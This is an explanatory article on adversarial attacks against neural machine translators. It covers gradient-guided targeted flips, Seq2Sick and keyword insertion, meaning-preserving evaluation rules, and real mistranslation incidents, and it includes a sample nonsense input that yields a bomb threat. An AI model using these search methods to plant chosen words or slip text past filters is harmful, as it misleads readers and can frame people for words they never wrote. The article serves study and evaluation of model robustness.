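# Targeted flips and malicious nonsense in machine translation

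## How machine translation works and how it is attacked

Machine translation uses computers to convert text from one human language into another. The leading systems are neural networks, which learn from millions of sentences that people have already translated. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion monthly users, according to company figures reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026). Most of the output is good, but some contains errors that no human translator would make, and an outsider who knows how can cause such errors deliberately.

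Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) give two examples in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*. They gave Google's English-to-German translator the sentence "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" and got a faithful translation. When they changed 100 to 102, the German gave the temperature as 22°C, a comfortable 72°F. This is a targeted flip, an edit to the input that changes one chosen output word into another chosen word. They also entered "I miii IllIII wgoing rr tobobombier the Laaand", which is barely English, and Google returned a clean German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country". This is malicious nonsense, a meaningless input whose translation is vulgar, threatening or otherwise harmful. Both inputs worked in April 2020, well before Google added its Gemini language models to the service.

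### From sentence to translation

Take the sentence "I am cold" on its way into German, where the right answer is "Mir ist kalt" (literally "to me is cold").

The program first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units of text a model reads or writes. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word. "I", "am" and "cold" are common enough to be one token each, while a rare word is split into several pieces. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) argued for using these pieces, and *First Result on Arabic Neural Machine Translation* (2016) called the practice a de facto standard, because it spares the network an enormous vocabulary. It also lets the model read almost any string, even "tobobombier", which splits into pieces the model has seen before.

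Next the program looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. The embeddings go into the encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence. The encoder produces a new list of numbers for each token, which also depends on the surrounding tokens. For example, "cold" has the same embedding in "I am cold" and "I have a cold", but the encoder's output for it differs.

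The neighbours get their influence through attention, which is at bottom a weighted sum. In the 2015 subword system the decoder, the half of the network that writes the translation, drew on the source through the formula

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_j is the encoder's list for source word j, α_ij is the weight on that word while the decoder is producing output word i, and c_i is the resulting mixture. For "kalt", the weights on "I", "am" and "cold" might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The network learns to produce these weights in training. That system still had recurrent layers, which work through a sentence one word at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and built the whole network around attention. Their design, the Transformer, has six identical layers in the encoder and six in the decoder, as *adaptNMT* (2024) describes it. Each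 encoder layer lets the tokens exchange information by attention and then passes the result through a small ordinary network.

The decoder gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary usually has 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, according to Wallace and colleagues. The program picks a token, feeds it back to the decoder, and repeats until the decoder produces an end-of-sentence marker. Each German word therefore depends on both the English source and the German already written.

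The program also needs a method for choosing words from the decoder's probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the decoder gives "Ich" a probability of 0.5 as the opening word and "Mir" 0.4. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step and never goes back, so it takes "Ich". The best continuation is "bin" at 0.5 and "kalt" at 0.8, which gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. "Ich bin kalt" is also a classic learner's mistake, since it suggests a cold personality. Beam search keeps several unfinished translations at once. With a beam of two, it also keeps "Mir", which continues with "ist" at 0.9 and "kalt" at 0.9. It then chooses the correct sentence, "Mir ist kalt", which has a probability of about 0.32.

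### Loss, gradient and BLEU

The loss is a number that is low when the model gives high probability to a chosen output. The standard version is the negative logarithm of that probability. "Mir ist kalt" has a probability of 0.32, so its loss is about 1.1. At a probability of 0.9 the loss would be 0.1, and at 0.01 it would be 4.6. Training means adjusting the parameters, the millions of numbers inside the network, until the loss on human translations is low. The loss can be calculated for any output, correct or not, so an attacker can choose "22°C" instead of the correct translation and look for ways to lower its loss.

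The gradient makes the search efficient. It is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when an embedding changes slightly. If the embedding of "cold" had only two numbers, (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient there were (3, −1), raising the first number by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.03, while raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.01. The attacker uses gradients to change the sentence while the model's parameters stay fixed, whereas training uses them to change the parameters.

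But no token sits 0.01 away from "cold". Replacing a token or a letter is a large step, and a gradient is reliable only for small ones. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) changed a letter in every word of their German test sentences and compared the rise in loss that the gradient predicted with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61. The predictions are far from exact, but they are good enough for the search to rank thousands of possible edits and try the most promising ones.

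BLEU is meant to measure translation quality. It takes the share of words in the output that also occur in a human reference translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, scaled to run from 0 to 100, with a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China". An output that only replaces "sad" with "happy" matches on 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 5 of 8 runs of four, so it scores 74. "It saddens me that Hong Kong is joining China" gets the meaning right but scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

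BLEU is meant for whole test sets, where such accidents mostly average out, and its scores are useful for comparing systems. Vaswani and colleagues reported 28.4 for English to German in 2017, and in 2020 Wallace and colleagues measured 32.0 for Google and 32.9 for Bing on the same set of news sentences. But one reversed word in the test set barely changes these scores, so a translator can keep improving on BLEU and still translate "sad" as "happy".

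### What the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone builds or chooses to make a model fail. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as anyone can with Google Translate. Wallace and colleagues had only black-box access to the Google, Bing and Systran systems, and could not see the probabilities the systems gave to words. So they trained an imitation model to copy a commercial system, using that system's translations, and attacked the imitation instead.

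White-box access helps surprisingly little if the aim is just to ruin a translation. Ebrahimi and colleagues edited the words of their test sentences, choosing the edits either by gradient or at random, and measured the resulting BLEU score. For French to English, swapping neighbouring letters by gradient lowered the score to 4.87, and random swaps lowered it to 5.20. For German, random swaps did slightly more damage, with a score of 4.74 against 4.94. The translation models in this experiment worked letter by letter and were so brittle that almost any edit broke them.

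The gradient-guided attacker's advantage became large when the attack had a specific goal, such as removing one word from the translation and leaving the rest intact. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by such goals. In their example, turning "good morning" into "attack them" is much worse than turning it into "fish bicycle", which a reader would recognize as an error.

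### Two opposite faults

A machine translation system has to ignore some differences in its input, such as typos, and respond strongly to others, such as an added "not". It can therefore fail by responding to differences it should ignore or by ignoring differences that matter.

One fault is that the output changes in a way it should not. Changing 100°F to 102°F should have changed the temperature in the German by two degrees, but the translation gave a different temperature on a different scale. Whether a change is a fault depends on what the edit does to the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted a changed spelling as an attack only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary. If someone changes German "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), a translation containing "nude" is correct.

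The opposite fault is that the output stays the same when it should change. Wallace and colleagues started with a malicious sentence in plain English and replaced its tokens, keeping only replacements that left the German translation unchanged. The result was English nonsense that was still translated into a threat in German.

Fixing unwanted changes in translations conflicts with preventing malicious nonsense. Training a system to recognize misspelled words is an obvious remedy for unwanted changes, but taken far enough, it also teaches the system to find "bomb" in the nonsense word "tobobombier".

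### Mistranslations in the news

Both teams cite a real case from October 2017. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook next to a bulldozer in the settlement of Beitar Illit. His Arabic caption was a morning greeting. Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him on suspicion of incitement. They released him after questioning him and realising their mistake. A police spokeswoman confirmed the mistaken arrest to Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*. Yotam Berger wrote in the original Haaretz report that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police would neither confirm nor deny this, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

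Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the error as a confusion between two words that differ by one character, which would make it a natural adversarial example. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. Commenters on Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) examined the screenshot and could not agree on the cause. One objected that the verb one letter away from the man's means "slaughter", whereas Facebook's output was the vaguer "hurt". Another suggested a different similar-looking word. A third found that some dictionaries list "to attack by morning" as a rare sense of the verb he used, in which case the software may not have confused any letters.

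The other standard case dates from 14 June 2019, during the Hong Kong protests against an extradition bill. Users noticed that Google Translate changed "sad" to "happy" when translating "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China" into Chinese. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that the news agency AFP got the same result, and that the translation was correct an hour later. Mothership's *Google translation of "So sad to see Hong Kong become China"* (2019) found that "upset" also became "happy", but other wordings were translated correctly. Some users suspected intent, and Mothership left open whether people had manipulated the service, which accepts suggested translations from the public. Google called it an unintentional mistake by a system that relies on patterns in existing translations. The error also appeared with some other pairs of countries or territories, which favours Google's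 account because it would be odd if someone had targeted Hong Kong.

Errors of this kind still occur. In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada mourning an actress. Meta's automatic English translation, as quoted by the broadcaster NDTV, began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday". Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. When the BBC looked again a day later for its article *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*, the error about the minister's death was gone, but in the new translation the dead actress was paying her own last respects.

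### Who could exploit this, and who would be hurt

Accidents like these surface when someone happens to type the wrong sentence, but Wallace and colleagues worry that an attacker could find them systematically. They mention slipping text past fake-news filters and embarrassing a company by making its translator produce offensive output. Ebrahimi and colleagues add that an attacker could remove words such as "not" or "kidding" from a translation, which can turn a joke into a confession. They also see a benign use in letting people make sensitive details in their own writing harder to translate.

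An attacker needs some control over the text that goes into the translator. Someone who posts malicious nonsense under their own name mostly endangers themselves, so the more worrying case is text that somebody else will copy, repost or be held responsible for. A targeted flip works better for this because "102°F" looks normal to an English reader, while anyone can see that "tobobombier" is odd.

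The people most exposed are those who must act on a translation without being able to read the source, and those who must answer for words they never wrote. A police stop can involve both. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a blog post by a working interpreter, recounts how a Kansas trooper used Google Translate in 2017 to ask a driver "Can I search the car?" The Spanish was closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine, and a federal court suppressed the evidence because the driver's consent had not been clear enough. A Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a similar ruling in 2021, and no one had tampered with the conversation in either case.

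## Targeted flips: finding the edit that changes one translated word

In a targeted flip, the attacker chooses an output word and its replacement, then searches for a change to the source sentence that makes the model output the replacement. For example, if "The soup is cold today" is translated into German as "Die Suppe ist heute kalt", the attacker might want "heiß" (hot) instead of "kalt" (cold). Wallace and colleagues ran this kind of search on their imitation models.

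### The search, step by step

The attacker measures progress with the cross-entropy of "heiß" at the position where "kalt" stands. This is the usual loss, computed for that one word, and it falls as "heiß" becomes more likely. To compute it, the attacker gives the model the English sentence and the German words "Die Suppe ist heute", then looks up the probability of "heiß" as the next word. If that probability is 1%, the loss is 4.6.

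One backward pass through the network then yields the gradient of this loss at every English token. If a token has embedding e and gradient g, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ should change the loss by about

(e′ − e) · g

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Say "today" has the embedding (0.5, 0.2) and the gradient there is (2, −1). The word "tonight", at (−0.4, 0.6), differs from "today" by (−0.9, 0.4), so the predicted change is 2 × (−0.9) + (−1) × 0.4 = −2.2. Two other words do less well on paper:

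| Replacement for "today" | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| tonight | (−0.4, 0.6) | −2.2 | 4.1 |
| again | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| here | (0.7, 0.1) | +0.5 | not tested |

The predicted loss for "tonight" is 2.4, but when the attacker runs the model on "The soup is cold tonight", the actual loss is 4.1, barely lower than before. Using "again" instead lowers the loss to 2.8, which raises the probability of "heiß" from 1% to about 6%. The step from "today" to "tonight" is too large for the gradient to be reliable, so an attacker who trusted the ranking would have kept the worse edit. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested the 50 most promising tokens at each position in the real model and kept the one with the lowest loss. They report that testing at least 10 was critical for strong results.

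The sentence is now "The soup is cold again". Changing one word alters the gradient at all the others, so the attacker recomputes it and repeats the procedure. Suppose the second round replaces "The" with "This" and raises the probability of "heiß" to 55%. The model then outputs "Diese Suppe ist wieder heiß" ("This soup is hot again"), and the search ends, although the soup is still cold in the English sentence.

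The attacker has to check the finished translation as well as the loss, because the loss measured how likely "heiß" was after "Die Suppe ist heute", and the new translation opens with other words. *targeted_flips.py*, a script from the code published with the 2020 paper, translates every candidate sentence in full and accepts a candidate if the wanted word has appeared and the old one has gone. If no candidate passes, the script keeps the one with the lowest loss and starts another round. It stops when a round fails to lower the loss, because the same sentence would produce the same gradient and candidates again.

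Without the gradient, this search would be very slow. Wallace and colleagues used a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens for English and German, so a 20-token sentence has about 655,000 variants that differ in one token, and the attacker would have to run the model on each. With the gradient, the attacker scores all of them after one forward and one backward pass, then runs the model on 50 candidates for each of the 20 positions, or 1,000 sentences.

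Wallace and colleagues took 200 news sentences whose German translations contained a word with a listed antonym, and tried to flip that word to its antonym. They succeeded for 87.5% of the sentences on their copy of Google's system, 79.5% on the copy of Bing's and 77% on the copy of Systran's. The edits replaced 10% to 13% of the tokens, which is two or three tokens in a sentence of 20. Far fewer of these flips worked on the commercial systems themselves.

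### How the method began with single letters

The ranking formula comes from work on text classification. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a network that sorted news stories into four sections. One story said that Soweto was marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the network put it under World with 57% confidence. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", it switched to Science and Technology with 95% confidence.

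The network read one character at a time, and the attack represented each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it was. Changing a into b moves the 1 from one place to another. The predicted change in loss is then just the difference between two entries of the gradient:

∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

J is the loss, and the two terms are its slopes in the directions of b and a. Inserting or deleting a letter counts as a series of such changes, because every later letter in the word moves one place to the right or left. For attacks that needed several edits, a beam search kept the ten most promising partly edited texts at each step. This search fooled the network on more than 90% of the stories, even when the network also had to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. The edits affected human readers much less. Crowd workers sorted the edited stories with a median accuracy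 of 85.7%, compared with 87.5% for clean ones.

The next year Ebrahimi and colleagues applied the method to translation. Their attacker could change, insert or delete a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, editing at most 20% of the characters in the sentence. They also separated two easily confused goals, removing a word from the translation and replacing it with a chosen one. To remove a word, the attacker raises the loss for that word until any other word takes its place. To replace it, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen word, which is much harder.

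An attack that removes a word by wrecking the whole sentence is not worth much, so Ebrahimi and colleagues scored each attack with a ratio:

BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p)

T is the original translation, T_adv is the translation after the attack, and T_p is T with only the chosen word changed, which is what a perfect attack would produce. A ratio of 1 means that the attack preserved as much of the original translation as a perfect one would. Changing "Feministin" to "FbeminisMin" turned "feminist" into "ruin" in the English translation and changed no other word, for a ratio of 1.00. Another attack removed a swear word by changing "verdammt" to "öberdammt", but it also changed half the translated sentence, for a ratio of 0.52.

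To remove a word from the translation of a German sentence, an attacker needed an average of 1.9 character changes when using the gradient to choose them and 6.5 when choosing at random. The averages were 1.9 and 7.7 for French, and 1.5 and 5.3 for Czech. These averages cover every attack that removed the word, whatever happened to the rest of the sentence. For German, the gradient-guided attacker also ran the translator about a quarter as often, but it saved little time overall because backward passes and sorting are slow too.

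Replacement was less successful. Most words in a translation model's vocabulary have almost no chance of appearing at a given point, so Ebrahimi and colleagues began with the easiest case, replacing a word with the model's second choice. When they tried for the word ranked 100th instead, the success rate fell more than tenfold. They did get "throwaway" in place of "competition", but they had to change "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which is too garbled to pass for a typing error.

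The translator in these tests was also poor, which made it easier to fool and makes its mistakes less impressive. One German sentence introduced a man as a violin maker and psychotherapist. Before any attack, the system called him "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". When the attacker, aiming for "psychopath", misspelled "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut", the translation became "a brick maker and a psychopath".

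### Forcing a word in anywhere

Many attackers don't need the target word to appear at a fixed position. An attacker who wants a German reader to see "verhaftet" (arrested) hardly cares whether it is the third word or the seventh. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) gave the attacker a list of keywords that had to appear somewhere in the output. Their motivating example is an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters keep an assembly in order. If the German translation has "verhaftet" instead of "hilft" (helps), the policeman is arresting them.

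Their loss works with logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives to words before it converts them into probabilities. For one keyword k it is

L = min_t max( −ε, max_{y≠k} z_t(y) − z_t(k) )

Here z_t(y) is the score of word y at output position t. The difference on the right is how far the keyword trails its strongest rival at that position. When the keyword is ahead, the difference is negative, and the floor of −ε stops the search from widening a lead that is already large enough. The minimum over t picks the position where the keyword trails by the least. If "Hund" (dog) trails by 6.1 at the first position, 1.3 at the second and 4.0 at the third, the loss is 1.3 and the search works on the second. With several keywords, the losses are added together, and the calculation skips any position that a keyword already holds so that two keywords do not target the same one.

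Cheng and colleagues also searched differently, moving the embeddings of all the words at once in the direction that lowers the loss rather than replacing one token at a time. After every step, they moved each embedding to that of the nearest real word. When they did this only at the end, all 100 attempts in a text-summarisation test failed, because the best points in the space were far from any word. They added two penalties, one for distance from real words and one that favours large changes to a few words over small changes to every word.

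On 500 English sentences averaging 11.5 words, the attack on an English-to-German system gave these results:

| Keywords forced into the German | Success | English words changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

With three keywords, the attacker rewrote nearly half the sentence. The translator was also an older recurrent network. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower when they attacked a Transformer that read pieces of words. They concluded that translators are harder to attack than image classifiers, partly because people can see a changed word but not a slightly changed pixel.

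Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, kept the free choice of position and tried to make the edits less conspicuous. Their loss has two parts:

L = L_adv + α · (1/n) Σ_i (1 − cos(v_i, v′_i))

L_adv is the cross-entropy of the keyword at whichever position is currently easiest. The second part compares each original token with its replacement, using embeddings v_i and v′_i. These come from a language model because a translator's own embeddings may not put words of similar meaning close together. The cosine is 1 for identical tokens and lower for unrelated ones, so every edit increases the loss, and replacing a token with a less similar one increases it more. The attack first ran with α at 10 and, only if that failed, with 4 and then 1, which permit larger changes.

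Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked two modern Transformers with 1,000 news sentences each, and got the French word "guerre" (war) into 99% of the French translations and "Krieg" into 84% of the German ones. Seq2Sick succeeded 87% and 27% of the time on the same task. When they repeated the test with less likely words, the tenfold drop seen in 2018 did not recur. For French, success rose from 76% with the second most likely word to 86% with the 100th, though the edited sentences drifted further from the originals. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the 2023 attack could choose where to put the word. When the researchers fixed the position in advance, their success rate dropped sharply.

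### When is a flip the translator's error?

A 99% success rate can be misleading because it doesn't show whether the edits changed the meaning of the source sentences. The instructions for the 2020 code, *adversarial mt*, give a small example. The user enters "I am sad", which the model translates as "Ich bin traurig", and asks for "froh" (glad) instead of "traurig". The attack quickly changes the English to "I am glad", which the model correctly translates as "Ich bin froh". This satisfies the loss but doesn't reveal anything about the translator's weaknesses.

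Seq2Sick has the same problem. In one published example, the keywords were "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), and the attack changed the source from "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". The result is no longer English, but it contains the word "dog", so a translator that writes "Hund" is translating correctly. In the summarisation tests, where the keywords were "police arrest", the attack wrote "detectives", "apprehended" and "cops" into the input. Cheng and colleagues checked whether their summarisation attacks preserved meaning by running 500 sentences through a sentiment classifier, and its output changed for only 2.2% of them. But a sentiment classifier can miss changes in meaning that don't affect sentiment, such as the addition of a dog.

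The 2023 attack penalises unlikely substitutions, but it does not forbid writing "war" into the English. Its 99% is therefore the rate at which the attacker got the word into the translation, and the rate of mistranslation could be much lower. A successful attack can also be harmless, as in the example that Sadrizadeh and colleagues print. The keyword was "programme", the second most likely word at its position. The attack changed the last word of a long sentence about bureaucracy, and the French for "rescue package" went from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". This is a cleaner attack than Seq2Sick's, which replaced "package" itself with "Programs", because the edit was far from the affected word. But both French phrases are acceptable translations of "rescue package", and forcing in the second most likely word does no harm when it is a synonym of the first.

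Researchers have tried several rules for excluding edits that deserve a different translation.

The oldest is the ban on misspellings that form another real word, which Ebrahimi and colleagues applied in 2018. It suits attacks on letters, because readers can usually still tell which word a misspelling stands for, but it does nothing for attacks that swap whole words. For these, Ebrahimi and colleagues had already tried strict conditions in HotFlip, where they also attacked a classifier of film reviews. The new word had to have an embedding close to the old one's and belong to the same part of speech, and common function words were off limits. Under these conditions, they found working attacks with one or two replacements for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right. Even then, one of the printed examples replaces "exudes" with "infuses", which has a different meaning.

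Wallace and colleagues took a lighter approach in 2020, barring the attack from inserting the wanted word or any synonym of it listed in two dictionaries of related words. They also had to bar the German word, "froh", because their model used one shared vocabulary for both languages and the attack could otherwise have put "froh" into the English sentence. With "glad" banned, the attack changes "I am sad" to "I am lee", which the model translates as "Ich bin froh". No dictionary gives "glad" as a meaning of "lee", so this is a real mistake. The public code may be less strict than the method in the paper. In one copy of *targeted_flips.py*, the synonyms of a banned word go onto the list of source words that the attack may not change, but according to the comment beside them, they are words it may not insert. This looks like a slip, but it may not have affected the researchers' results, because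 the public code is a cut-down version of what they used.

The "I am lee" example is still debatable because the ban restricts only the words the attack adds, not the words it removes, and here the attack removed "sad". The translator mistranslated "lee", but it could not have mistaken "sad" for "glad" because "sad" was no longer in the input.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed measuring the damage on both sides instead of listing forbidden words. An adversarial example, on their definition, should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. They give an attack the score

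S = s_src + d_tgt

where s_src is the similarity of the edited source to the original, from 0 to 1, and d_tgt is the share of the translation's quality that the attack destroyed. Quality here means similarity to a human reference translation. If S is above 1, the attack did more damage to the translation than to the source. In one of their examples, three misspellings left a French sentence 81% similar to the original, while the English shrank to the two words "de plus", losing 84% of its quality. That gives S = 1.65.

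They tested attacks that change up to three words and aim only to spoil the translation, comparing three rules for choosing replacements. The first allowed any word, the second only the ten words with the nearest embeddings, and the third only a scramble of the letters inside the original word. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), the first rule replaced "Pourquoi" with the French for "building", the second with "interrogate", and the third with "Puorquoi". On a Transformer translating French to English, the three rules had average scores of 0.98, 0.96 and 1.09. Choosing words with similar embeddings was no better than choosing freely, and only scrambled letters passed the threshold consistently across models and languages.

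That ranking depends on the similarity measure. Michel and colleagues used chrF, which scores overlap in short runs of characters, because it agreed best with human raters. But the agreement was moderate, with a correlation of 0.59 for French sources, and it was weakest, at 0.38, for the scrambled words that ranked first. Under METEOR, which accounts for synonyms, the nearest-word attack preserved the source better than scrambling did for Czech and German. Character overlap also fails to detect the edits that matter most in a targeted flip, since "He is happy" and "He is unhappy" share most of their letters but have opposite meanings.

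For attacks that insert a keyword, Michel and colleagues suggest changing both halves of the score to require that the keyword appear in the translation and its counterpart not appear in the source, a test that "I am glad" would fail. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation using Paraphrase* (2022) describes a different attack with the same aim, which draws its edits from a stock of paraphrases and selects one that should keep the meaning but still damage the translation.

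### How many successes survive a stricter test

In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a bilingual dictionary to count invalid successes in two earlier attacks, Seq2Sick and the 2020 targeted flips. They ran both on an English-to-Chinese Transformer, using 1,418 sentence pairs from a standard news test. For Seq2Sick, they called a success invalid if the attack had added an English equivalent of the keyword to a source sentence that had none. For the targeted flips, they checked only whether the original word disappeared from the translation, and called the success invalid if the attack had deleted that word's English counterpart from the source.

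By the old standard, Seq2Sick succeeded on 59% of the sentences, but 44% of these successes were invalid. The targeted flips succeeded on 46% of the sentences, and 68% of those successes were invalid. Excluding the invalid successes, Seq2Sick succeeded on roughly 33% of the sentences and the targeted flips on roughly 15%.

The figure for Seq2Sick is a fair correction of the original claim, but the one for targeted flips is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues tested only half of the attack's goal. Wallace and colleagues also wanted a specific antonym to appear, and "I am lee" shows that it can appear with nothing in the source to justify it after the original word has gone. The dictionary test would mark that case as invalid, even though the translation is still wrong. So 68% is probably too high an estimate of how many of the 2020 flips were correct translations, though it does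 show how often the attack removed a word from the translation by deleting it from the source.

Wu and colleagues then proposed their own rule. The attacker picks a source word, for example "working", and may edit any word except that one. The attack succeeds if the output contains none of the dictionary's Chinese translations of "working". All of them must be absent because an edit elsewhere in the sentence can give "working" a different sense that needs a different Chinese word. The edited sentence must still be fluent and meaningful, since in a string of unrelated words it is unclear how "working" should be translated.

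They also built an attack to suit the rule. For each position it keeps a table of probabilities over possible replacement tokens and adjusts the whole table by gradient, and then it draws up to 100 edited sentences from the table until one works. Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, penalise sentences that do not read well. The older methods had to follow the same rule in the comparison:

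| Attack on the Transformer | Success | Size of edit, relative to sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 10.6% | 32% |
| Targeted flips (2020) | 34.5% | 7% |
| Seq2Sick | 47.2% | 15% |
| New attack (2024) | 72.9% | 12% |

The problem persisted under the stricter rule. In nearly three quarters of the cases, editing other words made the translator drop or mistranslate a word that was still in the sentence. On a larger set of about 54,000 cases, the new attack succeeded 58% of the time. One reason these rates are probably somewhat high is that no dictionary lists every acceptable translation, so a correct but unlisted Chinese word counts as a success for the attacker.

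A bigger reservation is that many of the edited sentences did not clearly meet the third condition. Wu and colleagues asked people to rate edited sentences from 100 cases in which all the attacks had worked. For the new attack, the raters found 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Wu and colleagues stress that 94% were not meaningless, but their own rule requires sentences to be fluent and meaningful, and only a third clearly were. The earlier attacks did worse, with 21% to 30% rated meaningful.

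The rule also requires only that the correct translation disappear, whereas in a targeted flip the attacker also chooses what replaces it. Removal was the easier goal in the 2018 experiments too, so 73% is not an estimate of how often an attacker could turn "sad" into "happy" while leaving "sad" in the sentence.

The rule would also exclude the best-known flip, because changing 100°F to 102°F edits the targeted word, which Wu and colleagues forbid. Yet 22°C is clearly a wrong translation of 102°F. A person can judge such a case by working out what the edited sentence should mean, but an automatic test has no correct translation of that sentence to compare with, so it has to rely on rules about which words the attacker may change.

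## Why one changed character can alter a translated word

The searches described above succeed because a tiny edit can change which word a translation program produces. The edit changes the tokens, and attention carries that change to the rest of the sentence. The decoder then calculates the probability of each possible next word from both the altered source and what usually comes next in the target language. The program outputs the most probable word, however small its lead.

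### One letter, different tokens

Many translation systems get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in the training text, merges them into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The program then applies the merges in the same order to any new text. Suppose it has learned to merge g and r into "gr", e and y into "ey", and finally "gr" and "ey" into "grey". If someone types "greu", only the first merge applies, and the model gets three tokens, "gr", "e" and "u". A reader still sees three correct letters out of four, but the model learned one embedding for the whole word "grey", and the embeddings of these three tokens need not resemble it.

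In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) give an example from an English-to-French translator that Facebook had published. It translated "And I think about my father" perfectly, with a BLEU score of 100. They then put one invisible character after the "a" of "about". The rest of the word, "bout", is a French word for "end", and the translation became "Et je pense que c'est un bout de course pour mon père", roughly "And I think it's the end of the line for my father". The score fell to 19.3. In another version, they left "about" intact and put one invisible character after "think" and another after the "fat" of "father". The translation then included "ma masse adipeuse", or "my fatty mass".

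Splitting words into pieces lets a model read unfamiliar spellings, but the model may still not recognise the word. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, swapped two neighbouring letters inside every German word of four letters or more. The BLEU score of a leading translator that used byte-pair tokens fell from 34.2 to 3.4. When they instead inserted misspellings that real people had made, Google Translate's score for German fell from 38.7 to 18.6, and running Google's spellchecker first raised it only to 25.0. For Czech, the spellchecker lowered the score slightly. The misspellings affected about 40% of the German words, so the scores greatly overstate the effect of a single typo.

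### How the change spreads

The weights in attention come from scores that measure how relevant each token is at that point. The network turns the scores s into weights with the formula

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The weights always add up to 1, so a change in one token's score alters the weight of every other token. For example, when the decoder is choosing the adjective in its translation of "I am feeling grey", "grey" might score 2, "feeling" 1, and "I" and "am" 0. The weight on "grey" is then 0.61 and the weight on "feeling" is 0.22. If someone types "greu" instead, the pieces "gr", "e" and "u" might score 1, 0 and 0. The damaged word then gets a total weight of 0.50, and the weight on "feeling" rises to 0.29 even though its score is still 1.

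The encoder does the same kind of mixing in every layer, so its output for "feeling" also changes. An edit can therefore affect a word some distance away. In the French example, the invisible character was inside "about", but the translation also gained "c'est" and "de course", which correspond to nothing in the English. Wu and colleagues used the same effect to make a translator drop or mistranslate a word by editing only the words around it.

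### Near-ties

The decoder predicts each word from the source and from the translation so far. Suppose it has written "Ich fühle mich" (I feel) and must choose between "grau" (grey) and "froh" (happy). Bayes' rule separates the two influences:

P(grau | s, g) / P(froh | s, g) = [P(grau | g) / P(froh | g)] × [P(s | grau, g) / P(s | froh, g)]

Here s is the English source and g is the German written so far. The first factor on the right is how much more common "grau" is than "froh" after those German words, and the second is how strongly the English favours "grau". The network does not calculate these factors separately, but they are useful for understanding its output.

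Suppose "froh" is ten times as common as "grau" after "Ich fühle mich", so the first factor is 0.1. The decoder gives "grau" a probability of 0.46 and "froh" 0.41, a ratio of 1.12, so the evidence from the English favours "grau" by 11.2 to 1. An edit then weakens this evidence to 9.8 to 1. The ratio falls to 0.98, with "grau" at 0.43 and "froh" at 0.44. The probabilities have hardly changed, but a program that picks the most likely word now writes "froh", and the translation reads "happy" instead of "grey".

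If "grau" had started at 0.90 and "froh" at 0.02, the same loss of evidence would have reduced the ratio from 45 to 39 without changing the translated word. This helps explain why most random edits don't change a given word, and why attackers have to search for edits that do. It also fits what Ebrahimi and colleagues found in 2018, that forcing in the second most likely word was far easier than forcing in the 100th.

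Beam search doesn't remove the problem. It compares whole sentences rather than single words, but two sentences can also be nearly tied. Once "froh" is in the translation, the decoder generates later words that fit it, which can make the mistake read naturally.

### The "grey" example

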